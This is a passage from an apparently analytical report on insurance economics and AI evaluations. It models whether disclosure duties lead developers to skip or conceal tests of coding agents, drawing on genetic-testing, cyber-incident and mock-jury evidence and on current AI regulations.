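Society gains from testing and repair in all four cases. Premiums only move money between the developer and the insurer, so the total cost to society is the sum of the losses, the repairs and the test. That total is £2.8 million if nobody tests and £1.9 million if the developer tests and repairs what it finds. Repairing every agent without testing would cost £3.4 million, more than doing nothing, because four out of five repairs would be wasted.

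Testing can pay even if the insurer gives only partial credit for either clean results or repairs. If it credits repairs fully, testing pays as long as the premium after a clean result falls to about £2.1 million. If it credits clean results fully, testing pays as long as the premium for a repaired agent is below £7.5 million.

Insurers also have a commercial reason to give credit for clean test results. An insurer that charges £2.8 million to cover an agent known to be safe could lose the business to a rival offering the same cover for £1.5 million. But an insurer may not know how much a clean result should lower the premium. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, because the tests may have missed something worse.

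Suppose the evaluation catches only 80 per cent of dangerous agents. Of every 100 agents, 16 fail and 84 pass, including four dangerous ones. The break-even premium for an agent that passes rises from £1 million to £1.43 million. If the insurer credits both results and repairs, the developer's average cost rises from £1.9 million to £2.1 million, still well below the £2.8 million it would be without the evaluation. If the evaluation catches a share *s* of dangerous agents, the average cost in millions of pounds is 2.9 − *s*, so the evaluation pays for itself once it catches more than 10 per cent of them. An imperfect test can therefore be well worth running if the insurer has some idea of how much it misses, but an insurer with no idea may give no credit for it.

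### Hiding a bad result

A developer could also run the evaluation and keep quiet if the agent fails. Suppose that after a claim, the insurer has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the omission and avoiding the policy. The developer pays the ordinary £2.8 million premium and bears, on average, £5 million of the £10 million loss, so hiding the failure costs it an expected £7.8 million.

After testing, the developer may be tempted to hide the result. Disclosing it costs £10 million if the insurer ignores repairs, but only £5 million if the insurer credits them. An insurer that refuses to credit repairs therefore encourages developers to hide results as well as to avoid testing.

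Before the test, the comparison is different. If the insurer gives no credit for clean results, a developer that plans to hide a bad one has an average cost of:

0.1 + (0.8 × 2.8) + (0.2 × 7.8) = 3.9

Not testing still costs only £2.8 million. Without a disclosure duty, testing and hiding the result would cost £2.9 million, because hiding it would carry no penalty. The duty adds £1 million to that cost but nothing to the cost of not testing. A developer that wants to avoid a high premium will find it cheaper, and probably less troubling, not to test than to hide the result.

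The ranking changes if the insurer rewards clean results, because the developer can then show a good result and hide a bad one. This costs £2.46 million on average, which is less than staying ignorant. Ignorance is cheaper only if the chance of avoidance exceeds about 67 per cent. A secret repair would make concealment cheaper still, since it reduces the losses the developer may have to bear itself. Rewarding clean results without checking for missing ones could therefore replace ignorance with selective disclosure, at least until insurers become suspicious of developers that show them nothing.

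### What the duty changes

Even without a disclosure duty, moral hazard would discourage the developer in this example from testing, so the duty is not to blame for every test it declines. Suppose there were no duty and the insurer ignored clean results. The developer would pay £2.8 million whatever it found, and its insurance would cover the losses, so it would have no reason to spend even £100,000 on an evaluation.

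If the insurer credits clean results but not repairs, the disclosure duty does deter testing. Without it, the developer could test, then either show the insurer a clean result or keep quiet about a bad one and pay £2.8 million. Its average cost would be £1.46 million, so it would test. With the duty, an honest developer would face a cost of £2.9 million and would not test. But society loses little, because a fully insured developer that kept a bad result secret would have no reason to repair the agent anyway.

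The disclosure duty helps if the insurer gives credit for both clean test results and repairs. Without the duty, a developer with a bad result would hide it and pay £2.8 million rather than spend £5 million on a repair and the new premium. With the duty, an honest developer pays £5 million if it repairs the agent and £10 million if it doesn't, so it makes the repair.

The duty does most harm when the developer has its own reasons to find and repair the problem. Suppose a dangerous agent also costs the developer £3 million a year in lost customers, which no policy covers and a repair would prevent. Suppose too that the insurer doesn't lower the premium for clean results or repairs.

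| What the developer does | Average cost without a duty | Average cost with a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | £3.4 million | £3.4 million |
| Tests, repairs a dangerous agent and tells the insurer | £4.74 million | £4.74 million |
| Tests, repairs a dangerous agent and says nothing | £3.3 million | £3.6 million |

If the developer has no duty to disclose, it tests and quietly repairs the agent. Once it has that duty, with the same 50 per cent chance of avoidance, it does best by not testing, so a dangerous agent stays on the market. The margins are narrow, and a developer that stood to lose more customers would test anyway.

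Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find a similar trade-off for firms that must tell customers about dangers in their products. If a firm's knowledge is fixed, mandatory disclosure is better because customers can use the information. But firms learn more about their products when they can withhold bad news, which can make voluntary disclosure better overall. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect, since the firm pays for the harm whatever its customers know. That result doesn't carry over easily to an insured developer, because the insurer pays for the harm and the information affects the premium it charges.

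Shavell concludes in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, but that buyers may need the freedom to keep silent if they are to acquire useful information. A developer seeking insurance resembles a seller because it owns the agent and can improve it. But a seller who uses information to improve a house can expect a higher price for it, while a developer gets an equivalent reward only if the insurer charges less after the developer repairs the agent.

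### An unpredictable premium

So far the developer has cared only about its average cost, but a real company may also dislike not knowing what it will pay. Even if the insurer credits clean results and repairs, testing replaces a certain cost of £2.8 million with an 80 per cent chance of paying £1.1 million and a 20 per cent chance of paying £5.1 million. A start-up with £5 million in the bank could pay the £2.8 million if it didn't test, but a bad test result would bankrupt it.

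Testing is £900,000 cheaper on average, but a developer will still decline if it would pay more than that to avoid the gamble. Economists often represent this kind of caution with a logarithmic utility function, in which losing a pound hurts more the less money remains. On that assumption, a developer with £20 million regards the gamble, which costs £1.9 million on average, as equivalent to a certain cost of £1.98 million. This is less than the £2.8 million cost of not testing, so the developer tests. A developer with £6 million also tests, because its equivalent is £2.51 million. With £5.2 million, the equivalent is £3.25 million, so the developer prefers not to test.

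Economists call the risk of being placed in a higher-premium category "classification risk". Ordinary liability insurance doesn't cover it, because the policy pays for claims but not for a rise in next year's premium. This risk should discourage testing mainly at smaller firms, or at firms that could lose their cover entirely after a very bad result.

### How information can destroy insurance

Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that "information is of value only if it can affect action." He imagined an economy with one good, corn, in which everyone has the same beliefs, tastes and endowments, and next year's supply will be either 200 or 80 units per person. If nobody can change what they produce, a public announcement of next year's supply has no value, because prices change but everyone still consumes the same amount of corn.

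Hirshleifer then allowed people's endowments to differ, and the news became harmful. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 units in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, and a neighbour will harvest the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the two farmers can agree in advance to share, so that each is sure of 140. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who will harvest 200 won't sign. The total harvest is the same, but the farmers can no longer insure each other. He showed that risk-averse people in this position would pay to keep the news from coming out before they traded.

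Hirshleifer's argument assumes perfect markets and, in its simplest form, no production. If people can use the news to plant a better crop, that gain must be weighed against the added risk. Timing also matters, because farmers who have already made their agreement have no reason to fear the forecast. Hirshleifer wrote about trade in general rather than insurance companies, but the same reasoning applies to the coding agent. A test result that only changes the premium is like the forecast, while one that leads to a repair is like news that arrives in time to plant a different crop.

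Economists later applied this reasoning to people who could take a medical test before buying insurance. Doherty and Thistle (1996), in *Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets*, allowed for some people who already knew their risk and others who could find it out. They concluded that information can harm its owner if insurers can observe who has it and people can't conceal that they have it. Someone who can hide a bad result pays no more than before, and a good result may lower the premium. If the insurer will see any result, a risk-averse person may prefer not to take the test. When the insurer credits only clean results, the developer's costs are likewise lower if it can safely hide a bad result (£1.46 million) than if it must disclose one (£2.9 million).

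Barigozzi and Henriet's model in *Genetic Information* (2008) is the closest to the developer's problem because it lets people act on the test result. Nobody knows their own risk at first, but everyone can take a free and accurate genetic test. People can then pay for prevention, such as regular screening, which makes an illness less costly if it comes. People dislike risk, insurers compete until they make no profit, and insurers can see whether a customer takes the preventive measure. The paper compares four legal rules.

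| Rule | What insurers may do | Who takes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Demand new tests and see old results | Everyone, because insurers require it |
| Disclosure duty | See existing results, but not demand new tests | Only people for whom better prevention outweighs classification risk |
| Consent law | Use only the results that customers choose to show | Everyone, because a good result lowers the premium |
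| Strict prohibition | Use no test results | Everyone, but low-risk people end up with only partial cover |

Under the disclosure duty, people take the test only if it might change what they do. If prevention is very cheap, everyone chooses it without a test, and if it is very expensive, nobody chooses it even after a bad result. Testing is worthwhile only when the cost of prevention is between these extremes, and only if prevention reduces the loss enough or the gap between high and low risk is small. Barigozzi and Henriet expect people to avoid testing for Huntington's disease, where early detection does little good, but think some would test for the BRCA mutations linked to breast cancer, where it helps.

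The coding agent has a similar middle range of repair costs, including £2 million, in which the test can change what the developer does. If a repair cost less than £1.4 million and the insurer credited it, the developer would do better to repair the agent without testing than to leave it alone. If a repair cost more than £7 million, it would not be worth making even after a bad result.

Barigozzi and Henriet conclude that the disclosure duty is at least as good as the other three rules, and that strict prohibition is the worst. Under the duty, people stay ignorant only when the information would do them more harm than good. A Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract reports the same rules as best and worst in a model that also covers preventive measures insurers can't see. These results seriously challenge the view that ignorance under a disclosure duty is a failure of the law.

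But the ranking depends on assumptions that fit patients better than AI developers. In Barigozzi and Henriet's model, the person who decides whether to test also faces the illness, so the model includes nobody else's welfare. A coding agent harms its developer's customers, some of whom will never claim compensation. The premium will not include those losses, so the developer's choice may be good for itself and its insurer but bad for everyone else. Insurers can also check a mammogram record fairly easily, but they may struggle to verify that a change to an AI model has removed a dangerous behaviour. If the insurer in the example can't verify repairs, the developer's cost of testing rises from £1.9 million to £2.9 million, and it stops testing.

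### What an insurer can infer from silence

An insurer could respond to missing test results by assuming the worst. If developers with clean results want everyone to know about them, a developer that says nothing probably has something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument, known as unravelling, in papers published in 1981.

Suppose every developer has tested its agent, can prove the result and is free to keep quiet, and that every insurer knows this. If an insurer charges silent developers £2.8 million, those with safe agents will show their results and pay £1 million instead. Only developers with dangerous agents then stay silent, so the insurer raises their premium to £10 million, and they gain nothing by keeping quiet. If there are several grades of result, developers with the best results disclose first, then those with the next best, until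 only those with the worst are silent.

Unravelling can also push developers to test. If silence costs £10 million and testing costs an average of £2.9 million, testing is better even if the insurer ignores repairs. This is why everyone takes the test under the consent law in Barigozzi and Henriet's model. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a related finding by Emeric Henry: a firm that researches in private may do more research than one that researches openly, to counter the suspicion that it is showing only its best results.

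The argument weakens if insurers can't tell who has tested. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2023) traces this objection to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). Some developers may have no result because they lack the staff or a suitable evaluation. The insurer can't distinguish them from developers that keep quiet about bad results, so it must charge both the same premium. The break-even figure depends on how many developers have tested.

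| Share of developers that have tested | Chance that a silent developer's agent is dangerous | Break-even premium for silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 22 per cent | £2.96 million |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | £4 million |
| 90 per cent | 71 per cent | £7.43 million |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | £10 million |

When few developers test their systems, an insurer has little reason to treat one that reports no test results as a worse risk. A developer therefore loses little by staying silent, which helps to keep testing rare. It would lose more if testing were common. A market could therefore remain with very little testing for a long time, even if it would work well with a lot.

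If developers obey the duty of disclosure, it protects untested developers from this inference. Those with bad results report them, so the silent ones are those that haven't tested. Their break-even premium stays at £2.8 million however many others test.

Asking developers whether they have tested may not help much either. Barigozzi and Henriet note that if insurers can see who has taken a test but not the result, people behave as they do under a disclosure duty. The insurer can charge untested people a separate price based on average risk, so they no longer share a premium with people hiding bad results. Asking would push developers harder to test if the insurer refused to cover untested agents. Schudy and Utikal's (2012) prediction that patients under a disclosure duty will avoid collecting information also depends on insurers being willing to accept people whose risk they don't know.

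An insurer might also suspect that developers avoid testing because they are worried about what they would find. Suppose half of developers think their agent has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the other half think it has a 30 per cent chance. Both groups are right about their odds, and the insurer credits clean results but not repairs. The safer half tests, at an average cost of £2 million. The insurer realises that only the riskier half is left untested and charges them £3.7 million. Testing would cost them an average of £3.8 million, so they still decline. The insurer's inference is correct and its price is fair, but the developers most likely to have a dangerous agent are the ones that don't test. If the insurer credited repairs too, testing would cost the riskier half only £2.3 million, and they would test.

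A developer can also learn selectively. Escudé studies an adviser who can investigate for free and in secret but can't freely lie about the findings. If the adviser can prove at least some good news, the other side learns everything the adviser found, so the adviser gains an advantage only by choosing what to investigate.

This matters most when an insurer has a cut-off. Suppose an insurer accepts a coding agent only if the chance that it is dangerous is at most 10 per cent. If 20 per cent of agents are dangerous, a perfect evaluation would pass the other 80 per cent. A weaker one that passed every safe agent but missed 44 per cent of the dangerous ones would pass 89 per cent, and just under 10 per cent of those would be dangerous. A developer would therefore be more likely to get cover by choosing the weaker test, even if it fully disclosed the result and the test's weakness.

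On Escudé's analysis, the insurer would get the most information by giving credit only for conclusive proof of safety, because the developer would then have a reason to learn everything about its system's safety. This rule would be hard to apply to AI because no developer could supply conclusive proof, so a clean test result would earn no credit.

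## Evidence that fear of disclosure reduces testing and record-keeping

The models show when a developer would save money by not testing, but not whether real people respond to that incentive. Researchers have looked for such responses among patients offered genetic tests and companies dealing with cyberattacks. Others have asked mock jurors how they would treat a company that had studied a danger in its own product.

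### Genetic tests and life insurance

In the 1990s, researchers in the Australian state of Victoria recruited 131 people who had developed bowel cancer before the age of 45, along with their relatives. Eighteen of the 131 carried a mutation in one of the genes that correct copying errors in DNA. About one person in 3,000 has such a mutation, which greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. From 1999, the researchers wrote to participants in the affected families and offered them free genetic counselling and a test.

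At first, the letters did not mention insurance. In August 2003, the researchers realised that anyone who learned about their genetic risk might have to disclose it when applying for new life, trauma or disability cover, because Australian law required applicants to disclose relevant facts they knew. From September, they warned people about this before sending the letter and again in the letter. They also explained that health insurance and existing life policies would not be affected.

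Keogh, van Vliet and colleagues compared the two periods in *Is uptake of genetic testing for colorectal cancer influenced by knowledge of insurance implications?* (2009). Of the 47 people who received no warning, nine (19 per cent) did not obtain their test results, compared with 29 (49 per cent) of the 59 who were offered the test after the change. The difference is 30 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 13 to 47). Adjusted for age, sex, education, earlier colonoscopies and history of cancer, the odds of declining were about four times as high in the second period.

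Much like the developer, these people had less to disclose if they declined the test. But Keogh and colleagues say they cannot claim the change in procedure caused the fall in testing, because they did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

The new procedure also gave people an extra chance to say no, because they could decline the letter, and 11 did. Of the other 48, 18 declined, or 38 per cent. This is still twice the original rate, though the difference is only just significant on a standard test. Leaving out all 11 probably overcorrects, because some of them would have declined at a later step anyway.

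The sample has other weaknesses. In the first group, 43 per cent had already had bowel cancer, compared with 24 per cent in the second, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference. The first group also came from only 11 families and the second from 14. Relatives often discuss such decisions, so the 106 participants may represent far fewer independent choices.

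The researchers did not follow up people who answered no, so their reasons are unknown. If insurance was the reason, the warning should have had the most effect on people who still expected to buy life cover, who were presumably younger. The study found no sign that the effect varied with age, but it was too small to rule out such variation.

A carrier could respond to the result by having bowel screening. Keogh and colleagues cite evidence that screening reduces the risk of cancer by 56 per cent in carriers who have not yet had cancer. Under Barigozzi and Henriet's model, we might therefore expect many of these relatives to have taken the test. There is little sign that people relied on colonoscopies instead of finding out whether they carried the mutation, since those who had already had a colonoscopy were much less likely to decline the test.

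They may also have doubted that insurers would take screening into account. In *Life insurance and genetic test results*, Keogh and Otlowski (2013) describe a man they call James, who was in his early twenties when an insurer refused him full cover because he had discussed testing with a genetic counsellor. He later tested positive for a mutation, and two other insurers refused to cover him for cancer. James complained because he understood that regular colonoscopies greatly reduced his risk. Australian insurers must consider such measures, according to *Genetic discrimination by Australian insurance companies*, but people interviewed for *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* reported that some insurers had not. An AI developer faces the same problem if its insurer gives no credit for fixing the faults that tests find.

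Even planning a test can count against an applicant. *How are genetic test results being used by Australian life insurers?* describes two women who were refused cover while waiting for results, and a man who was refused because he planned to take a test for Huntington's disease. The underwriter noted that he was "about to undergo genetic testing due to family history". Three cases can't show how common this was, and the family history alone might have worried the underwriter. But if AI insurers reacted the same way, a developer that listed next month's evaluation on its application could be less likely to get cover than one with no plans to test.

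There is also evidence that people can worry about insurance and still want a test. Keogh and colleagues mention a survey that asked 300 Jewish Australians a hypothetical question about testing for a genetic variant that slightly increases the risk of bowel cancer. Although 54 per cent were concerned about discrimination by insurers, 94 per cent said they would take the test. In the Victorian study, where the choice was real, 30 of the 59 people in the second group still obtained their results.

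Patients could avoid the duty to disclose a test result by buying life insurance before taking the test. The life, trauma and disability policies in the Victorian study were "guaranteed renewable", so customers who already had one did not have to report later changes in health. A business with annual cover could delay disclosure this way for a year at most.

### Restrictions on insurers' use of genetic results

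Several countries have tried to remove the deterrent by limiting what insurers can use. According to Keogh and colleagues, by 2009 the British insurance industry had voluntarily agreed not to ask for results from clinical research, and not to require customers to disclose bad results from predictive tests for most life, critical illness and income protection policies. A 2008 US law prohibited health insurers from using genetic data to set premiums or decide eligibility. *Health professionals' views and experiences of the Australian moratorium on genetic testing* lists the UK, many other European countries and Canada among those that restrict or ban the use of genetic results in life insurance.

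Australia was slower to act. In 2017, Tiller, Otlowski and Lacaze wrote in *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* that life insurers could still require applicants to disclose all their results, including those from research and from tests bought directly by consumers. Even people who tested privately therefore could not withhold their results from an insurer that asked. In 2019, the Financial Services Council, an industry body, introduced a partial moratorium that stopped life insurers from using genetic results for policies of up to A$500,000.

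Concern about discrimination was still widespread after the moratorium began among the 27 people interviewed for *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, all of whom had experience of genetic testing. Most thought that the protection was inadequate and that the government should legislate. The interviewees had all answered an earlier survey and agreed to discuss the subject further, so they may have been more worried than most people who take such tests. The interviews also can't show how many people took a test because of the moratorium.

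Insurers object to such restrictions mainly because of adverse selection. A woman who learns she has a high risk of cancer could buy A$2 million of life cover at the ordinary price. If many people did this, the insurer would have to charge everyone more, and healthy customers might buy less cover or none. A limit such as A$500,000 reduces the problem by capping how much cover a person can buy on these terms.

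*How are genetic test results being used by Australian life insurers?* reports that Australian insurers processed 455,000 applications in 2005, of which 400 involved people who had taken genetic tests. That is fewer than one in 1,000, so adverse selection could hardly have been a serious problem then. But the figure may be low partly because worries about insurance put people off testing, and genetic tests have since become much cheaper. Adverse selection would be a more serious problem in AI insurance, where a single developer's undisclosed finding could lead to a very large claim.

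### Missing reports after cyberattacks

Companies have lawyers, budgets and staff whose job is to find problems, so they may behave differently from patients. Evidence about companies comes from two studies of cyberattacks, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). Both rely on the same 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, so they should not count as independent findings.

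The researchers spoke to 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. They covered 70 per cent of the law firms, and 65 per cent of the investigation firms, that worked with more than two cyber insurers. They presented some of their findings at an online workshop, where practitioners persuaded them to drop one of 12 claims. They did not interview in-house lawyers at the companies that had been attacked.

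After a cyberattack, a US company typically hires an outside lawyer, who helps to hire and direct the technical investigators so that their findings will stay privileged if customers sue. This does not always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, partly because the bank had given the report to its board and dozens of technical employees, which suggested that it was for business purposes rather than legal advice.

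Many lawyers responded by making sure that there was no report to hand over. Schwarcz and colleagues asked 23 lawyers about this in detail. None of them always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75 per cent of cases produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at most 25 per cent did afterwards. An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". These are personal estimates, but they suggest that written reports have become less common.

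Lawyers also influenced the reports that investigators did write. One former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a server was vulnerable. Several lawyers kept all recommendations out of reports. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, a future claimant can point to the other six. An AI developer would have the same worry about an evaluation report that recommended changes to its agent.

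Lawyers were more willing to request a written report when an attack had succeeded despite strong security than when the company's defences were very poor or it had handled the attack badly. Anyone who studied the surviving reports would therefore get too favourable a picture of how companies are attacked.

The interviewees disagreed about how much the lack of written reports mattered. Investigators said that IT staff needed written findings to check their progress and to persuade managers to pay for improvements. The investigators also complained that lawyers made mistakes when passing on technical advice. Most lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough. Each profession had an interest in its own answer, and Woods and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more attacks later.

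### What cyber insurers could no longer learn

Insurers received almost nothing in writing from the investigators. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigation report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims. Lawyers usually gave insurers a short account by phone, and insurers complained that it was often inaccurate or too vague. One broker said lawyers would present slides but refuse to provide copies or let anyone photograph them.

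As a result, insurers had trouble finding out which security measures prevented claims. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter redesigned the company's approach to ransomware risks using personal judgement, "not from real data". Other insurers admitted they might not know what to do with a technical report if they had one. Access to such reports would not have solved the problem by itself, but insurers had little chance to learn without it.

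The lawyers wanted this secrecy mainly because they worried about people who might sue their clients, not because they feared the insurer. They thought that showing the insurer a report might destroy the report's legal protection. The insurer usually wanted secrecy too, because it would have to pay the damages. Insurers had even helped create the practice, since many of their emergency phone lines sent customers straight to a law firm. An insurer deciding whether to renew an AI developer's policy is in a different position, because it would benefit from learning about a problem before agreeing to cover it.

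Some direct evidence concerns insurance. A few lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they withheld documents partly because an insurer might use them to refuse a claim or raise the premium. One insurer tried discussing attacks with customers after paying their claims, hoping they would speak more openly. Customers and their lawyers often remained guarded, even though this sometimes led the insurer not to renew the policy.

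Interviews are a poor way to measure prevalence or cause, so the studies cannot show how common these practices are across the economy. They do show that experienced advisers will go without a useful record to keep it from an opponent. Schwarcz and colleagues also note that few cyberattacks lead to lawsuits, and that the firms most insistent on secrecy often handle relatively small cases. They suggest that some law firms may emphasise legal risk because doing so keeps them in charge of investigations. A company might therefore go without useful records even when it gains little by doing so.

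Some companies did produce reports when somebody with enough power required them. The payment card industry's rules require a certified investigator to examine breaches involving card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council. In another case, a foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the investigator's report, and the company handed it over.

### Security tests before an attack

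Many companies commission penetration tests before any attack, although they have a reason not to. Courts rarely treat the results as privileged, so a claimant may obtain a bad report and use it to argue that the company knew about the weakness.

Yet most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this was only a theoretical reason not to test. They believed the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that someone would later use the report against the company. Some lawyers did worry that the lack of privilege might discourage clients from testing or make testers less frank.

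Fear of disclosure weakened the written results more than the tests themselves. Several lawyers tried to prevent alarming assessments, such as those that marked weaknesses in red. After a penetration test with terrible results, one lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. Lawyers defended such changes by saying that testing firms often exaggerated problems to sell more services, which may sometimes have been true.

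Schwarcz and colleagues found so little evidence that fear of disclosure distorts testing before an attack that they left such testing out of the new legal privilege they proposed. This is the best evidence against the claim that fear of disclosure stops companies from testing. But a company that decides not to test has no reason to call an outside lawyer, so the interviewees may have seen few such decisions. The company's own lawyers would have been more likely to know about them.

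### How jurors treat companies that analysed a risk

A company may also fear how a jury will react to its analysis. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, attributes the award partly to the company's own comparison of fire risks with the cost of changing the design. He also describes a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. Chrysler had considered and rejected a stronger latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for new tooling.

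Nobody can tell from these cases what the jurors would have done if the companies had never made the calculation. Viscusi therefore asked almost 500 jury-eligible people to consider an imaginary car accident. He varied whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk.

Two abstracts of the paper differ on the main result. According to a summary from Harvard, jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically compared risks and costs. The abstract in Vanderbilt University's archive says only that a sound analysis did not make such an award less likely.

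Jurors also awarded more money if the company had placed a higher value on safety in its calculations, because they used that value as a starting point. For example, a company that valued each life at $5 million might receive a heavier punishment than one that used $1 million, even though it would have been willing to spend more to prevent deaths.

In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing safety against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, he reports that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors. Fear of such punishment should therefore be weaker in England, where judges decide almost all civil claims without a jury and punitive damages are rare.

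The participants in the 2000 experiment also answered individually, whereas a real jury deliberates. More importantly, the company in the experiment had analysed the risk and then decided not to improve the car. Participants may have been punishing it for knowingly leaving people in danger. Viscusi thinks liability should depend on whether the company made the right choice, regardless of whether it did the calculation. Many people would reply that it is worse to accept a danger knowingly than to overlook it. In a published comment on the paper, MacCoun finds the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. Ford had rejected an $11 safety change to that car on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

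This distinction matters to a developer that discovers its agent deletes data. If the developer repairs the agent before release, it has little in common with the company in Viscusi's experiment. If it decides the repair costs too much and releases the agent anyway, its evaluation report could be the most damaging document in a later trial. Viscusi's results therefore give a developer a reason to avoid testing mainly when it expects not to repair what it finds. The experiments measured how jurors behaved, so they don't show that any company has avoided an analysis for this reason.

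### Which field is most like AI?

The evidence differs in what people gave up, who they feared, and how much they could have done with the information.

| Field | Was the test avoided, or only the record? | Whose use of the information caused concern? | Could the person or company act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | The test | Life insurers | Yes, through regular screening |
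| Security tests before an attack | Mostly the frank written report | Claimants | Yes, by repairing the weakness |
| Investigations after an attack | The written report | Mainly claimants, sometimes insurers | Yes, by preventing another attack |
| Corporate risk analysis | Not measured | Jurors | Yes, by changing the design |

Security testing before an attack is the closest match to an AI evaluation. In both cases, a company asks specialists to make its own system fail, and they produce evidence that a claimant would want. If AI developers behaved like the companies in the cybersecurity studies, most would still run evaluations, but their lawyers would soften the reports or leave them unfinished.

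AI developers may, however, have less reason to test than companies guarding against cyberattacks. An attack can shut down a company's own business, so a penetration test is useful even if the insurer never rewards it. When an AI agent deletes customers' data, much of the loss falls on the customers. A company can also fix a weak password in minutes and check that the fix worked, whereas a developer may be unable to remove a dangerous behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity evidence therefore understates the risk that developers will avoid testing when they would bear little of the harm or have no good fix available.

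For those developers, the Victorian study may be a better guide, since it concerned insurance directly and found that testing itself fell. But it was small, and a patient deciding whether to take a genetic test differs from a company in at least two important ways. Some people would rather not know about a serious illness even when insurance is not an issue, while companies have less reason to avoid distressing news for its own sake. Some companies also have customers who insist on seeing test results before they buy.

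## Do AI firms have reason to avoid tests or records?

Some patients avoided a genetic test, apparently to protect their insurance, whereas most companies kept testing their networks and toned down the reports. An AI firm has a good insurance reason to stay ignorant only if five premises hold:

1. Test results are material, so the firm must disclose them to its insurer.
2. A bad result worsens its insurance terms more than a clean one improves them.
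3. The firm may lawfully remain ignorant.
4. Insurance matters enough to its finances to affect what it tests.
5. Ignorance has no larger cost that cancels the saving.

The weakest premise for a company with $100 billion in the bank is not the weakest for a start-up.

### Disclosure and its effect on terms

Under English law, a dangerous test result is probably material, because a prudent underwriter would want to take it into account. But the largest developers are American. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its head office in San Francisco. If California law governed its policy, Anthropic would probably have to volunteer such a result. Under New York law, it generally would not have to disclose the result unless the underwriter asked about evaluations.

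What a developer has to disclose also depends on the scope of its policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, used for its declared purpose. A developer with such a policy would have little to disclose about an unreleased model until it wanted to add the model to the schedule. Under an ordinary technology errors and omissions policy, a test finding about that model could matter for disclosure as soon as the developer planned a release.

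The evidence on price comes mainly from cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe insurers that relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its security. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue or industry, and companies that spent more on security often got no discount. They expect AI risks to be even harder to assess, because few insurers employ anyone who could audit an AI system, and brokers and clients will press for light assessments.

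This supports only half of the premise. An insurer that sets its price by revenue doesn't charge less after a clean test result, but it may not charge more after a bad one either, in which case insurance would neither reward nor punish testing. The steepest rises in cyber premiums, when insurers doubled or tripled the price for many customers, followed an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. A company could not have avoided that surge by not testing its own network.

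A bad result can hurt a developer more through the other terms of the policy. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes insurers using renewals to exclude AI risks, attach special conditions to them, or give them a sublimit, a lower cap for one type of loss. An underwriter who learns that an agent deletes data can add a sublimit for deleted data in a single line. A clean result brings no equally simple benefit unless the developer is applying to a specialist AI insurer, which may refuse cover without one.

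The premise is therefore plausible for an ordinary insurer but doubtful for a specialist. It also fails where the policy already excludes AI risks. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, though insurers may not use them all.

### Duties to test that exist apart from insurance

The *Insurance Act 2015* probably doesn't oblige a developer to run new tests, but other laws may, and a firm with a duty to test can't choose to stay ignorant. A duty only to publish or report what the firm knows can make ignorance more attractive, for the same reason that the duty to an insurer can.

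| Law or policy | Must the firm test? | Must it publish or report? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, and it must document its adversarial tests | Yes, it must report serious incidents | The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 53, for large frontier developers | Only as far as its own published safety framework promises | Yes, both | In force since January 2026 |
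| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly through the developer's own framework | Yes, both | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal policy | No general duty | A task force demands immediate disclosure of incidents | Legal force unclear |
| Negligence and product liability | Not in advance, but a failure to test can lead to liability | It may have to warn users of dangers | Unsettled for AI |

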